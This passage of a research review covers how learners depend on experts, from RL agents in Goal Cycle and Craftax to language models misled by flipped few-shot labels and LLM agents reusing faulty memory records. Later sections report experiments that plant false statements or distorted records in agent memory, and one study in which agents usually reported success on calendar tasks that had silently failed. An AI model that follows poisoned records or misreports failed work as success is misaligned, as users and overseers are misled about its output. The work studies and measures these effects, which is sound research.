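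The argument applies only while the novice earns nothing. Even then, many practical algorithms subtract an estimate of the expected reward from *R*ₜ, and errors in this estimate produce some gradient early in training, though the gradient fades as the estimate approaches zero. The learner in the two-room world could reach a goal by chance, and would do so more often when it was near the expert. Reward could therefore reinforce staying close to the expert, which probably explains why an ordinary algorithm was enough there.

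Ndousse and colleagues ran their main experiments in Goal Cycle, a two-dimensional predecessor of GoalCycle3D. It is a 13 × 13 grid with three goal tiles and similar scoring, except that only one direction earns points and a wrong tile loses 1.5. With three tiles, a guess at the second is right half the time, so guessing loses a quarter of a point on average. The guess would reveal the order, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to use this information scores better by stopping after the first tile.

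All the agents that trained alone learned to stop after one tile, which limited their return to 1. Every agent that trained beside experts with the standard algorithm, PPO, did the same. Such an agent earns nothing after entering its first tile, so *R*ₜ is zero for the rest of the episode and its remaining time near the experts contributes nothing to the gradient.

The remedy was an auxiliary loss, an extra training signal like GoalCycle3D's attention loss. Extra layers predict the next image *s*ₜ₊₁ from the current one and the agent's action, and training reduces the average error:

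L = (1/*T*) Σₜ |*s*ₜ₊₁ − *ŝ*ₜ₊₁|.

To predict the next image, the network has to anticipate where any expert in view will go. The prediction error is generally not zero even when the reward is, so a demonstration can change the layers that the prediction shares with the policy. The loss helps the network represent what the expert is doing, and learning from reward can then build on that representation.

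Most of the five agents trained with experts and this loss eventually scored higher than the experts, though performance varied widely and some runs failed to learn. Agents trained alone with the same loss did much worse, so the loss by itself doesn't explain the improvement. These experts had to find the order by trial and error in each episode. The learners waited while the experts took the penalties, then followed the experts.

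### What a drop after removal means

That strategy works only when experts are present. Ndousse and colleagues followed one of the successful agents through training, testing it both with experts and alone. At first it could solve the three-goal game by exploring. After about 500,000 episodes, its solo score began to fall while its score with experts kept rising. The agent had learned to follow experts when they were present and not to explore when it was alone. They show this change in learning curves for a single random seed and don't give final scores in a table.

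The agent had become less willing or able to find an order by trial. It can't have forgotten the order, because nobody had shown it one in the solo episodes. It had been getting the experts' knowledge afresh in each episode and keeping nothing that would let it do without them in the next. A large drop after removal can therefore mean that the learner depends on its expert without having retained what the expert knows. A small drop doesn't show that the learner retained a lot, because one that had absorbed the whole skill would do as well after removal as one that had ignored the expert and learned alone.

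The team also took the agent after about 500,000 episodes and switched its training to 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts. The agent kept its solo skill and could still use experts in games with three or four goals. It also did better alone than agents that had only trained alone, which were stuck at a return of 1. But the switch came at about the time the dependence began, so the experiment shows how to prevent dependence but not whether an agent can recover from it.

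An agent can do worse without the expert and still have learned part of the task. In *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2026) trained agents to find an invisible patch at a fixed place in a square arena whose four walls looked different. Up to five other agents shared the arena, some walking straight to the patch and others wandering at random. The team then tested each trained agent alone and with a single agent sitting on the patch.

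Some agents barely moved when alone, as expected of a pure follower. Others used the walls to cover much of the distance but needed to see another agent to finish. Both kinds could take far longer alone, even though the second kind had learned much of the route. To tell them apart, Govoni and Romanczuk compared the directions in which each agent moved at each place, with and without company. Some agents took about the same time in both tests but followed noticeably different paths, so equal scores could hide an effect of the other agent.

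### Copying that shapes what a learner stores

Removing the same expert can affect two learners differently. Keßler and colleagues looked inside their simulated learners to find out why. Each learner used one of two simple cues rather than inferring what the expert wanted or believed.

With the first cue, "decision biasing", a learner combines two rules for choosing its next move:

π = (1 − ω) π_own + ω π_social.

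π_own favours moves to which the learner has given high values, π_social picks the move that brings it closest to the expert, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight on following. With the second cue, "value shaping", the learner adds a fixed bonus to its stored value for each move it sees the expert make, in the square where the expert made it.

At the end of each simulation, the team measured how closely the learner's stored values correlated with the expert's. Even learners that had never encountered an expert ended up with somewhat similar values, because they had explored the same world. Nearly all those that had used an expert had values closer to the expert's, especially near the rewards. Learners that also stored a map of where each move led ended up with a map more like the expert's, although neither cue altered the map directly. The cues led them to the places the expert visited,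 and their own experience there filled in the map.

The exception was decision biasing without a map, which fell below solo level after the expert left. It had useful values only along the paths it had followed, and no map to work out the rest. Value shaping still performed well after the expert left, with or without a map, but decision biasing with a map eventually performed best.

Some of the collapse may come from the design of the simulation. The followers without a map ignored walls when they judged their distance from the expert, so they were worse at following even before the expert was removed. Keßler and colleagues also tuned the social learners' settings for the ten episodes with an expert, but the solo learners' settings for all twenty. The learner that failed alone therefore had settings suited to having an expert present, as the Goal Cycle agent did.

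The expert in these simulations was well trained, so a learner that became more like it usually became more accurate too. A wrong demonstration would help show whether the learner was copying the expert or just becoming more accurate. If the expert wrongly valued a poor reward above a good one, and the learner's values shifted towards that mistake more than a solo learner's did, the extra shift would have to come from the expert.

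### Craftax: a removal that changed nothing

Ye and colleagues found no benefit from an expert in Multi-Agent Craftax, a grid game modelled on Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fend off zombies, and can complete 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting coal. The team trained experts, froze them, and then trained new agents beside them for 100 million steps. Some of the new agents had an auxiliary loss like the one that had worked in Goal Cycle.

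The scores are average achievements per episode. The experts themselves averaged 15.84 ± 1.78.

| What the learner could see in training | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert throughout | 14.44 ± 1.37 | 15.44 ± 1.35 |
| Expert for the first 50 steps of each episode | 14.68 ± 1.31 | 15.12 ± 1.29 |
| No expert | 15.44 ± 1.28 | No separate score |

Without the auxiliary loss, the cultural transmission score (CT), the average gain over the solo score as a fraction of the expert's, is

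CT = ½ × (14.44 − 15.44)/15.84 + ½ × (14.68 − 15.44)/15.84 = −0.056,

and with it,

CT = ½ × (15.44 − 15.44)/15.84 + ½ × (15.12 − 15.44)/15.84 = −0.010.

These match the values in the paper's text, though its table caption gives them in the opposite order. Ye and colleagues report an error of about 0.08 on each, so neither differs clearly from zero. They conclude that the agents have little ability to acquire skills by social learning.

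The numbers don't support such a broad conclusion, because the agent that never saw an expert scored only 0.4 achievements below the expert. A learner that copied the expert perfectly and scored 15.84 in both conditions would have had a CT of (15.84 − 15.44)/15.84, or about 0.025. That is less than a third of the reported error, so the test could not have detected such a learner. To reach a CT of 0.16, twice the error, a learner would have had to average about 18 achievements, two more than the expert.

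The size of the error in CT is uncertain. If the ± values are independent errors in the averages, it is closer to 0.10 than 0.08, because the solo score appears in both halves of the formula and its error counts twice. But the ± values may instead be standard deviations between episodes, like the error bars in another of the paper's plots. If the scores were averaged over 50 episodes, as in that plot, the error in CT would be about seven times smaller, or 0.014, and −0.056 could be a small but real loss from having an expert in view. Even then, a perfect copier's CT of 0.025 would be less than twice the error.

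Another weakness of the result with the auxiliary loss is that its solo baseline comes from an agent without the loss. In a separate comparison of agents trained without experts, Ye and colleagues found that the loss lowered performance on almost all achievements. If it would have lowered a solo agent's score by one achievement, the right baseline would be 14.44 and CT would be +0.053, which is still within the error but positive instead of negative.

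Unlike in most experiments, "removing" the expert here only made it invisible to the learner. The expert kept acting in the same world, and the learner could use any table the expert built. The team did this to separate the benefit of watching an expert from the benefit of sharing its tools. In their experiments without experts, players used their own tables less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked among the four players' tables at random. The expert may therefore have given the solo learner some help, even though the learner never saw it.

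Learners that could see the expert may rarely have had it in view. A player sees only a 7 × 9 patch of the grid, and Ye and colleagues found that agents didn't stay close to one another unless they earned a bonus for it. With the bonus, they learned to follow each other but completed fewer achievements, perhaps because they explored less and gathered fewer resources. Ye and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary loss didn't help because agents were too far apart, since an agent can learn about others from this loss only when they are in view.

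Earlier work gives good reason not to treat the null result as a lack of ability. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong tiles from Goal Cycle, their agents no longer learned to rely on experts, although the same method had produced agents that followed experts successfully when each mistake carried a 1.5-point penalty. *Social learning in goal navigation tasks*, a 2020 project report on the work that led to that study, describes a similar null result in a cluttered grid where agents could find the goal easily enough alone. Both cases suggest that agents able to learn from an expert may not do so when learning alone is easy.

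A better expert would give learners more room to improve in Craftax. Matthews et al., in *Craftax*, report that an agent trained for a billion steps in the original single-player game averages 90% of the optimal reward. If an expert in the multi-agent version completed 90% of the achievements, it would average 19.8. A learner that matched it would have a CT of (19.8 − 15.44)/19.8 = 0.22, nearly three times the reported error. The experimenter could also compare learners much earlier in training, when those without a visible expert still scored badly. The full version of Craftax is harder, and the methods Matthews et al. tried made little progress in it, so a suitable expert there might have to be a person.

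A two-option test would work even if the learners had no room to improve their scores. The experimenter could train two experts that complete the same achievements in different orders, for example one that makes its sword before its pickaxe and one that makes the pickaxe first. Separate groups of learners would then train beside each expert. If the learners tended to adopt their own expert's order, they would have copied it, even if every group scored the same as agents that had never seen an expert.

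## Language models given false examples in the prompt

In few-shot prompting, a user writes several solved examples of a task into a language model's prompt and then adds an unsolved one. The solved examples act as the expert. In-context learning means learning from them without any change to the model's weights. The tests are unusually easy to run here because an experimenter can delete or falsify the examples by editing the prompt.

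### One prompt in three versions

Suppose a model has to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the prompt includes two labeled reviews as examples. Leaving out both examples removes the expert. The examples are a right demonstration if their labels are correct and a wrong one if both labels are swapped.

| | No examples | Correct examples | Flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | Left out | Positive | Negative |
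| "I walked out after an hour" | Left out | Negative | Positive |
| New review, without a label | "Warm, funny and clever" | "Warm, funny and clever" | "Warm, funny and clever" |
| Answer from prior knowledge | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Answer from the labels in the examples | None to follow | Positive | Negative |

Only examples with flipped labels can show whether the model uses the labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) ran all three versions on eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On a set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 90.4% of the time without examples, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The drop with flipped examples shows that examples can strongly affect the model's answers, even though correct ones barely changed its accuracy.

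Even so, 47.4% is hard to interpret because, with only two labels, every wrong answer matches the flipped labelling. A model that guessed would look the same as one that followed the examples half the time. Tasks with more labels help distinguish guessing from copying. When the same model sorted news articles into four topics, flipped examples lowered its accuracy to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers matched the flipped label, close to the 18.7% expected if its errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong labels. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from confusion rather than copying.

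Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

These tests differ from those on GoalCycle3D in several ways. The GoalCycle3D agent lost points by following a wrong route, while a language model receives no reward as it answers. Instead, the flipped labels compete with the meanings that words such as "positive" acquired in training. The examples also stay in the prompt while the model answers, so the experiments test whether it follows them rather than whether it can recall them. Finally, a flipped label is wrong only by ordinary usage. A user who swaps every label may want swapped answers, and the model would then be right to follow the examples.

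### Why random and flipped labels gave different results

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. It compared their performance when given correctly labeled examples, randomly labeled examples and no examples. Prompts with examples usually contained 16. The models generally performed better with correctly labeled examples than with none. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification tasks.

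Other changes to the examples often lowered performance more than wrong labels did. Replacing the example texts with random sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Examples that contained only texts or only labels were about as useful as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned which labels were available, what kind of text to expect and how to format an answer.

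A year later, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the example labels in two-label tasks. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label was flipped. If it had followed the flipped labels perfectly, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%.

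The two results are compatible, because random labels contain no consistent rule for a model to learn. Suppose a model begins with odds of a million to one that the labels have their usual meaning rather than the reverse, and it assumes that one label in ten is a mistake. Each correct label multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each flipped label divides them by 9. After *c* correct and *f* flipped labels,

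new odds = old odds × 9^(*c* − *f*).

If 16 random labels happen to include eight correct and eight flipped ones, the odds do not change. Seven flipped labels and no correct ones divide the odds by about 4.8 million, enough for the model to assign a higher probability to the reverse meaning. This imaginary model uses every label, but random labels would rarely affect its answers. The noisy bot and the anti-expert in GoalCycle3D differed in the same way.

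| What the model takes from the examples | Accuracy with random labels | Accuracy with consistently flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the format and the names of the labels | High | High |
| The labelling, weighed against prior knowledge | Usually high | Below chance, given enough examples |
| The labelling, with no use of prior knowledge | About chance | Far below chance |

A high score with random labels shows that the examples can help without being correct, but it does not show that the model ignores their content. Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

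Wei and colleagues tested whether models learn from the content of the examples by replacing the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". These words have no usual meaning for the task, so a model can answer correctly only by learning from the examples what they stand for. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more.

Both size and training mattered. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31% accuracy with flipped labels, but versions trained to follow written instructions never fell clearly below chance. The same training made them better at learning from examples labelled "foo" and "bar", but it seems to have strengthened their reliance on the familiar meanings of labels even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped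 labels, even though that training included none.

### Where false examples change the answer

A model misled by false examples may have failed to work out the right answer, or may have worked it out and then replaced it. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the right answer at successive stages of the network's computation.

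The researchers tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, including three trained to follow instructions. They used 14 text-classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic, plus an artificial dataset in which the task was to sort objects into plants, sports and animals. For each model and dataset, they built 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples each. In the false prompts, every example of a given class had the same wrong label.

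Given 40 examples, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate when their labels were false than when they were correct. Accuracy fell by 15 points with random labels and by 12 with an even mixture of correct and false labels. In tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J became about twice as likely to choose the specific false label that the examples supported, so at least part of the drop came from copying.

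These models process text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, *h*, for every word or word fragment, and a final step converts the list into a score for each possible next one. The "logit lens" applies that final step early, to the numbers at layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = *W* · LayerNorm(*h*_ℓ).

*W* is the model's own conversion matrix, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers. Unlike a probe, the method needs no extra training, and it reads the activity in the form the model uses to produce an answer.

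In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. After a "critical layer", it kept improving with correct examples but declined with false ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. On all but one dataset, GPT-J answered prompts with false examples better when it was stopped after layer 16 than when all 28 layers ran. The other ten models showed a similar pattern.

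The next step was to disable parts of the later layers by setting their output to zero. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. The table shows average accuracy in three models.

| Model | False examples, whole model | False examples, late heads disabled | Correct examples, whole model | Correct examples, late heads disabled |
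|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

Disabling the late heads in GPT-J recovered ten points with false examples and lost only one with correct examples. Disabling the other main part of those layers recovered less than one point. But GPT-NeoX did not improve without its late heads, so the explanation fits some models much better than others.

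Halawi and colleagues then searched for individual heads that copied false labels. Suppose a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then asks about a beet. A "false induction head" attends to the labels of those earlier vegetables and makes "sport" more likely as the answer. The team scored each head by

Σ(attention to labels of the same class) − Σ(attention to all other labels)/(*L* − 1),

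where *L* is the number of possible labels. They picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J using only the artificial dataset, then disabled them on the other 14. The gap between correct and false prompts shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. Disabling five random heads barely helped.

Comparing prompts had shown that false examples caused errors, but it could not show which parts of the network were involved. Disabling the heads showed that the same small part of the network accounted for much of the effect across different tasks. More than half of the gap remained, so either other parts of the network are also involved or zeroing the heads did damage that hid some of the benefit.

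### Learning a false rule from sums

Copying a wrong label can be fairly shallow, since the label is already in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) uses a task where the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. The examples are sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. For 3 + 3, a model that uses ordinary addition should answer 6, and one that has learned the false rule should answer 7.

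All six models in the study learned the rule from the false demonstrations to some extent and applied it to new numbers, and they did better with more examples. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (14 billion) were nearly perfect with eight examples. The models could not have succeeded by copying an earlier answer, because the test excluded any sum whose expected answer had appeared in the examples.

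To find how one of them, Gemma 2 9B, did this, the team used path patching. Like the memory swaps proposed for GoalCycle3D, it copies activity from one run into another, but it lets the change travel only along chosen connections. The donor run had ordinary sums as examples, and the recipient run had off-by-one sums. If *D* is the score for 6 minus the score for 7, the effect of a copy is

(*D* after the copy − *D* with false sums) / (*D* with ordinary sums − *D* with false sums).

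The effect is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores ordinary addition. One head in a late layer had an effect of 0.27.

The search found three groups of heads. The first group appears to detect that the answer given in each example differs from the one the model was about to produce. The second carries the "add one" rule to the new sum, and the third helps combine that rule with other information into a final answer. Ye, Jia and Ren call the second group "function induction heads" because these heads seem to pass on an operation rather than a particular word.

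With 16 false examples, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the team replaced the output of six function induction heads with their output from the ordinary sums, that figure fell to 0%, and the model added correctly every time. Replacing six random heads changed little. The team also ran the reverse test, adding the output of the six function induction heads and three weaker ones to a run on a simple prompt of the form "2 = 2, 3 = ?". This shifted the model's scores towards 4.

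The same six heads mattered in other tasks with a shifted answer, such as choosing the next letter after the right option in a multiple-choice question. They were also involved in base-8 arithmetic, but the model had learned much less of it than its overall accuracy suggested. It got 93% of sums right when the base-10 answer was also correct in base 8, but only 16% when both digits had to change. Sums of the first kind are like correct demonstrations in the sphere game, because a learner can match them without having learned the rule.

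### How disabling a component can mislead

The accuracy gap between correct and false prompts can shrink because the model answers correct prompts less accurately, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. On a hate-speech dataset, disabling the five GPT-J heads narrowed the gap by 29%, but part of that narrowing came from a 6-point drop in accuracy with correct examples. Studies therefore have to report the two accuracies separately.

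Setting a head's output to zero, like patching, can put the network in a state it would never normally reach, especially if that output is usually far from zero. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the output with its average instead. Ye, Jia and Ren used output from a similar prompt, which is safer still. The model's perfect score on ordinary addition shows that it was still working normally.

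Other heads may also take over from a disabled one. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then asked about an animal with the other label, "dog". Accuracy was 12% or less in all six models, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In one model, copying in the output of four heads from a balanced prompt undid about 88% of the effect. But setting leading heads to zero did not reduce the effect, and it also lowered accuracy with balanced examples. These heads can therefore restore the right answer when they receive the right information, even though the wrong answer does not depend on them. An experimenter who had only disabled them might have concluded that they played no part.

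Liu also found that, with one-label prompts, accuracy read from the middle layers of a Llama model was close to 100% and fell to zero a few layers later. This resembles the GPT-J result and suggests that the right answer was present in the middle layers and then lost. However, the measure covered only test items whose answer was "dog", so a preference for that word in the middle layers would also produce 100%. Accuracy with balanced examples also fell, to 49%, so the later layers lowered accuracy even when the examples were good.

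### What still holds for newer models

Later evidence weakens the claim that labels matter little. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, on 100 film reviews. Each prompt contained 32 labelled examples and no instructions.

| Share of examples mislabelled | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning, in tokens (word pieces) |
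|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have scored 2% in the last row, so this model had adopted them almost completely. Its score fell by 24 points when half the labels were wrong, a much larger drop than random labels had caused in the models of 2022. Its reasoning was longest when three quarters of the labels were wrong, probably because no simple rule fitted them all. In one such case, it considered whether the labels were reversed, rejected the idea because some examples didn't fit, and then guessed that the labels depended on whether the number of e's was even. Looking for an unusual rule was reasonable, since the model had no instructions.

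Reasoning models can copy more than labels. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes models that treated a worked example as equivalent to a new problem with similar wording, and copied its intermediate steps or even its conclusion when they did not apply to the new problem.

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) studied recent commercial models that choose from a fixed list of options. For each text, a program selected similar labelled examples from a pool and added them to the request. When 30% of the pool had plausible but wrong labels, accuracy fell by 7.0 points in a model called Jev and by an average of 12.6 points in six others. Four of those six then did worse than with no examples. In 2022, GPT-J had done better with examples that were always wrong than with no examples.

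Bodner's tests on Jev also separate the effect of losing good examples from the effect of seeing bad ones. Deleting examples lowered scores by 13.1 points less than mislabeling them did, so most of the harm came from the false information. Wrong labels that all pointed to one rival option lowered scores by about 13 points more than wrong labels spread over several. This supports the distinction between random and consistent errors in models much newer than those where it was first found.

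Min and colleagues' finding about label names has held up better. When Liu gave small models examples with varied nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the right answer. The models took their list of possible answers from the examples.

Following flipped labels does not seem to require a large model. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with little more than a billion parameters learned consistently flipped labels in some tasks. However, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone still worked very poorly when the answers to a navigation puzzle were flipped. The number of examples also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many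 more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on recent general-purpose models. It used 3,500 problems in subjects such as physics and history. Each prompt presented a false theory, gave several worked examples that followed it, and then asked for the answer that is true in reality. The wording hinted that the theory was, for instance, one person's opinion. Among answers that matched either reality or the false theory, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real-world answer 55% of the time. The five other leading models did so between 14% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 45% of the time.

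The team also removed parts of the prompt for a family of Qwen3 models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Removing the examples raised the share of answers that matched reality by 30 points on average. Removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 8 points, so the examples influenced the answers much more than the claim they illustrated. Greater model size didn't help. The share was 28% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 24% for the largest, with 14 billion.

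There is less evidence about what happens inside newer models. In Qwen3 4B, Li, Liu and colleagues found late-layer units that favoured the false answer when examples were present. Replacing the activity of the top 50 with activity from a prompt without examples moved the model towards the true answer, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect. But the shift was small, so most of the examples' influence probably doesn't depend on these units. None of these internal experiments used a model with more than 20 billion parameters. It is also unclear whether a reasoning model that writes thousands of words before answering relies on similar heads.

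Li, Liu and colleagues also tried a form of the mixed training that Bhoopchand and colleagues had proposed for GoalCycle3D. In some training prompts, the rule in the examples applied to the question. In others, the wording indicated that it didn't, and the right answer contradicted the examples. Across four models, this training raised the share of answers that matched reality by about 9 points and scores on an ordinary test of in-context learning by about 6. Older training methods, in which following the examples was always correct, lowered the share by as much as 15 points. However, the language models had a written hint about when to distrust their examples, which an agent beside an anti-expert would not have.

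## Language-model agents that reuse faulty records of past tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, for example by running code or operating an app. Many agents save a record of each finished task and add some of these records to the prompt for later tasks, where they serve as demonstrations, much like the labelled examples in a few-shot prompt. The expert in these records may be a person, another model or the agent itself on an earlier run. In the last case, the agent's own mistakes can become unintended wrong demonstrations.

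Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the usual cycle. The memory holds pairs of a past task and what the agent did. When a new task arrives, an encoder turns its description into a list of numbers *u*. The program compares *u* with the list *v* for each stored task, often by cosine similarity:

sim(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|).

For each task, the program puts the few most similar records into the prompt, the model carries out the task, and the program decides whether to store the result. A faulty record is therefore most likely to enter the prompt when the new task resembles the recorded one. Each record plays the role of the expert. Because the model's weights never change, deleting a record removes its influence, unless the agent has already stored other records that depend on it.

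### Similar tasks, similar outputs

Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records and is given four records of past tasks for each new task. The second predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds and is given one record. The third classifies network traffic by type of attack and is given three.

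As the memories grew, the retrieved tasks became more similar to the current ones, and the agents' outputs became more similar to the stored outputs. The team call this "experience-following". The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar right answers. The team also plotted running averages over a long series of tasks, and these can rise together simply because the memory is growing.

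The measure of similarity for the driving agent is also unclear. The main text describes a comparison with the retrieved record, but the appendix describes a comparison between the predicted path and the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

Two interventions on the driving agent give better evidence. One kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's own stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected records from the start, and the gap widened when the program stored every run, or every run that a language model approved. The gap closed when the program stored only runs close to the correct path, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own records worked slightly better than the corrected ones.

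In the other intervention, the team added random noise with a variance of 5 to the paths in the initial memory and stored no new records. The success rate fell rapidly within 500 tasks. Errors could not build up in a fixed memory, so the noisy records must have lowered the success rate directly. If the noise was independent in each coordinate, it moved each point by about 2.8 units on average. A path counts as a success only if its average error is below 2.5, so an agent that copied a noisy record exactly would usually fail.

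These interventions show that the content of the records affects success, but not that the agent repeated a particular error, because noisy examples could have confused it instead.

### One task under four conditions

Planting a mistake in an agent's records can help show whether the agent copies errors or is just confused. Suppose an agent has to add up a firm's July invoices, and its memory contains at most one record, chosen by the experimenter. In the faulty record, the agent added up the June invoices but left out every one whose number ended in 4. The July instructions require every invoice to be counted, so the agent has no good reason to treat the omission as company policy. The results below are invented and assume 100 runs in each condition.

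| Record in the prompt | Right total | Leaves out exactly the invoices ending in 4 | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 1 | 21 |
| June invoices, added up correctly | 91 | 0 | 9 |
| The same record with the planted mistake | 34 | 57 | 9 |
| Renaming a folder of photos, in a record of equal length | 72 | 1 | 27 |

The most informative comparison is between the correct record and the faulty one, which have the same length, subject and layout and differ only in the planted mistake. The agent left out those invoices in 57 runs with the faulty record and in none with the correct one, a difference that a longer prompt can't explain.

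The runs without a record measure how often the model makes this mistake unaided, which has to be rare for the same reason as with a wrong loop in the sphere game. They are also needed because a correct record can prevent the mistake. If the model made the mistake in 30% of runs without a record, in none with the correct record and in 30% with the faulty one, the mistake rates for the two records would differ by 30 percentage points even though the faulty record had not raised the rate.

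The irrelevant record shows the effect of a longer prompt, which in this example lowers success from 78% to 72%. Comparing the irrelevant record with the faulty one is less informative than comparing the two June records, because any record of a similar task, even a correct one, might make the agent less careful.

Success rates alone would not be enough to detect the copying. An agent merely confused by the faulty record might also get 34 totals right, but make the planted mistake only once and 65 assorted other mistakes.

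### Experiments with faulty and irrelevant records

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, used a similar design, with the agents' own earlier runs as the demonstrations. Agents built on six models completed a task with a calendar, to-do list or email service and then a similar task. For some agents, one detail of the service changed between the tasks without notice. For example, the highest priority on a four-point scale might change from 1 to 4. The change made the earlier run a wrong demonstration, although it had been correct at the time.

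When the documentation did not explain what the numbers meant, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks with no record of an earlier run, 100% with a valid record and 23% with an out-of-date one. Every agent with an out-of-date record used the old meaning in its first attempt. The team tested each change in both directions, so a preference for one version could not have produced this result. But the request in the earlier run also stated what the numbers meant, so the agents may have relied on that statement rather than copied their own earlier actions.

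Another change renamed the calendar field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". Even when the current tool definition listed the new name, agents with out-of-date records succeeded in only 49% of tasks involving this kind of change. The service accepted the old name but stored the event without participants, and the agents usually reported success. Agents also reused details that the task left open, such as the format of the start time. This is good evidence of copying, because the task gave them no reason to choose the same format again.

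Xu and colleagues found much less harm when they wrote the earlier run themselves and included a step that checked the result. The agents copied the check as well as the outdated call. An experimenter who writes such a record for the invoice test could therefore underestimate how much harm an agent's real records do.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents irrelevant records, removed records, emptied them but kept their headings, and shuffled their steps. On most tasks, agents did much worse when complete records of past runs were missing, empty or irrelevant. Short written lessons drawn from past runs had much less influence, and even replacing them with meaningless symbols usually changed success very little.

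The effect of the records also depended on the task. On one set of 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent answered 62 correctly with its normal records and 63 with irrelevant ones. The model may already have been able to answer without records. As in the Craftax experiment, an unchanged score can't show whether the agent used the demonstration.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, tested how long a faulty record influences a chatbot by putting either a false statement or a matched true one in its memory. With Qwen2.5-7B, the false statement raised the share of answers containing the error by 58 percentage points on the next turn and by 4 points on the twelfth. The team analysed only conversations in which the error had entered memory, so these figures don't measure how often a chatbot stores an error.

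The error could remain in memory after it had disappeared from ordinary answers, and a direct question could bring it back. Three turns after the team planted the error, correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, correcting the conversation removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%.

A faulty record can do less harm when the agent has other evidence for the right answer. In *MemDoctor* (2026), distorted records raised an agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points over a matched control. The increase was 68 points when nothing else supported the right answer and 10 points when other records or images did. The agent quoted the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers.

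### Errors that pass into new rules

Some agents also write general rules from their past runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways an error can last. In error propagation, the agent retrieves a stored error, which affects a later task. In error reproduction, the agent follows a faulty rule, stores the resulting run, and later uses that run to write a new rule containing the same error. Deleting the original rule leaves both the run and the new rule in place.

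The probability that one round of rule-writing produces and stores a faulty rule in this way is

*q* × α × η.

*q* is the chance that the agent writes the rule from runs that had a faulty rule in their prompts, α is the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and η is the chance that the program stores it. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.1. To show that errors are inherited, α has to be higher than the fault rate among rules with no faulty ancestor, since agents also write faulty rules for other reasons.

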